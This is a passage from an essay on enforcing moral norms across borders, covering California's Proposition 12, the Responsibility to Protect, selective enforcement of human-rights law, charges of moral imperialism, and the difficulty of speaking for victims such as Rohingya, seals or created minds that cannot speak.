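The Court did not decide whether Proposition 12 was good policy, and Congress could still override the law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the dissenters, warned that states might use such laws to force their morality on each other. One state might ban fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, and another might ban goods from employers that don't pay for abortions.

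Refusing to buy something is less coercive than sending warships, and it lets objectors avoid supporting a practice they condemn. But producers may sell to someone else, as slave traders did after 1807. If Californian shoppers stopped buying pork from cramped farms, those farms could still sell to people in other states, who eat the other 87% of the pork. The refusal helps more animals if the market is large enough that some farmers change their practices to keep selling there.

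### Short lists and powerful exceptions

Countries have agreed on common rules mainly by keeping them narrow. The Responsibility to Protect covers four crimes, all against human beings, and does not cover poverty, dictatorship or the treatment of animals. It omits most of what a suffering-focused group cares about, as well as the lifeless planets that matter to a preservationist. But the list can grow. In 1807 most of the Atlantic powers still allowed the slave trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how decades of treaty negotiations produced a growing consensus that slavery was a "crime against humanity".

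Powerful countries have often exempted themselves from the enforcement of human-rights law. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that no country could take it to the International Court of Justice without its consent, and China also rejects the court's jurisdiction under the convention. When Yugoslavia tried to sue the United States over the 1999 bombing, the court removed the case from its list. The permanent members of the Security Council can also use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies.

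Selective enforcement doesn't make each act of enforcement wrong. A captive on a Brazilian ship was wronged just as much, even though captives on American ships went unrescued. But selective enforcement gives the governments that face punishment a reason to see the rule as a weapon, and weaker offenders a reason to seek a powerful ally.

States also neglect foreign victims when helping them would require large sacrifices. Kaufmann and Pape observe that the United States withdrew from Somalia after losing 18 soldiers. They also say that nobody tried to save Cambodia from the Khmer Rouge, who killed more than a million people. Vietnam did invade and drive them from power in 1979, but mainly because they had been attacking Vietnam. The UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave and allowed the Khmer Rouge to keep Cambodia's seat. States that intervene only when it serves their interests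 can still save lives, but victims can't rely on them when no such interests are at stake.

### Moral imperialism and the victims' own claims

Critics see much of this history as moral imperialism, in which powerful societies present their values as universal and use them to rule others. King Leopold II of Belgium justified his colony in the Congo partly as a campaign against slave traders. His agents then forced people to collect rubber, and historians think millions died. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that a declaration of rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The legal scholar Makau Mutua argued in 2001 that human-rights campaigners too often tell a story of savages, victims and Western saviours.

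The usual reply is that many of the people asking for outside help are victims of the governments that sovereignty protects. Representatives of three Rohingya organisations, for example, joined The Gambia's delegation at the International Court of Justice. Drafters from China, Lebanon and India also helped write the Universal Declaration, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta had its first article changed from "all men" to "all human beings". If people ask for protection from their own government, outsiders who refuse out of respect for local culture are accepting that government's account of the culture.

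It is not always clear who speaks for the victims. Myanmar, for example, has had two representatives abroad who took different sides, neither of them Rohingya. In 2019 Aung San Suu Kyi, then the civilian leader, defended the country when it was accused of genocide against the Rohingya. The army overthrew her in 2021. According to the United Nations' transcript of the General Assembly debate of July 2026, a delegate who claimed to represent Myanmar but opposes its military government asked the world to protect the country's people and cut off the army's supply of weapons and jet fuel.

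The reply from victims' claims also has much less force when the victims can't speak. Seals could not ask for the European ban, but Inuit hunters could object to it, and many said that it had destroyed the market for their sealskins despite the exception meant to protect them. Seals may still have a strong claim to protection, but people who act on their behalf have to rely on evidence that the animals suffer. The same would be true of created minds that could not speak, or whose makers had designed what they said.
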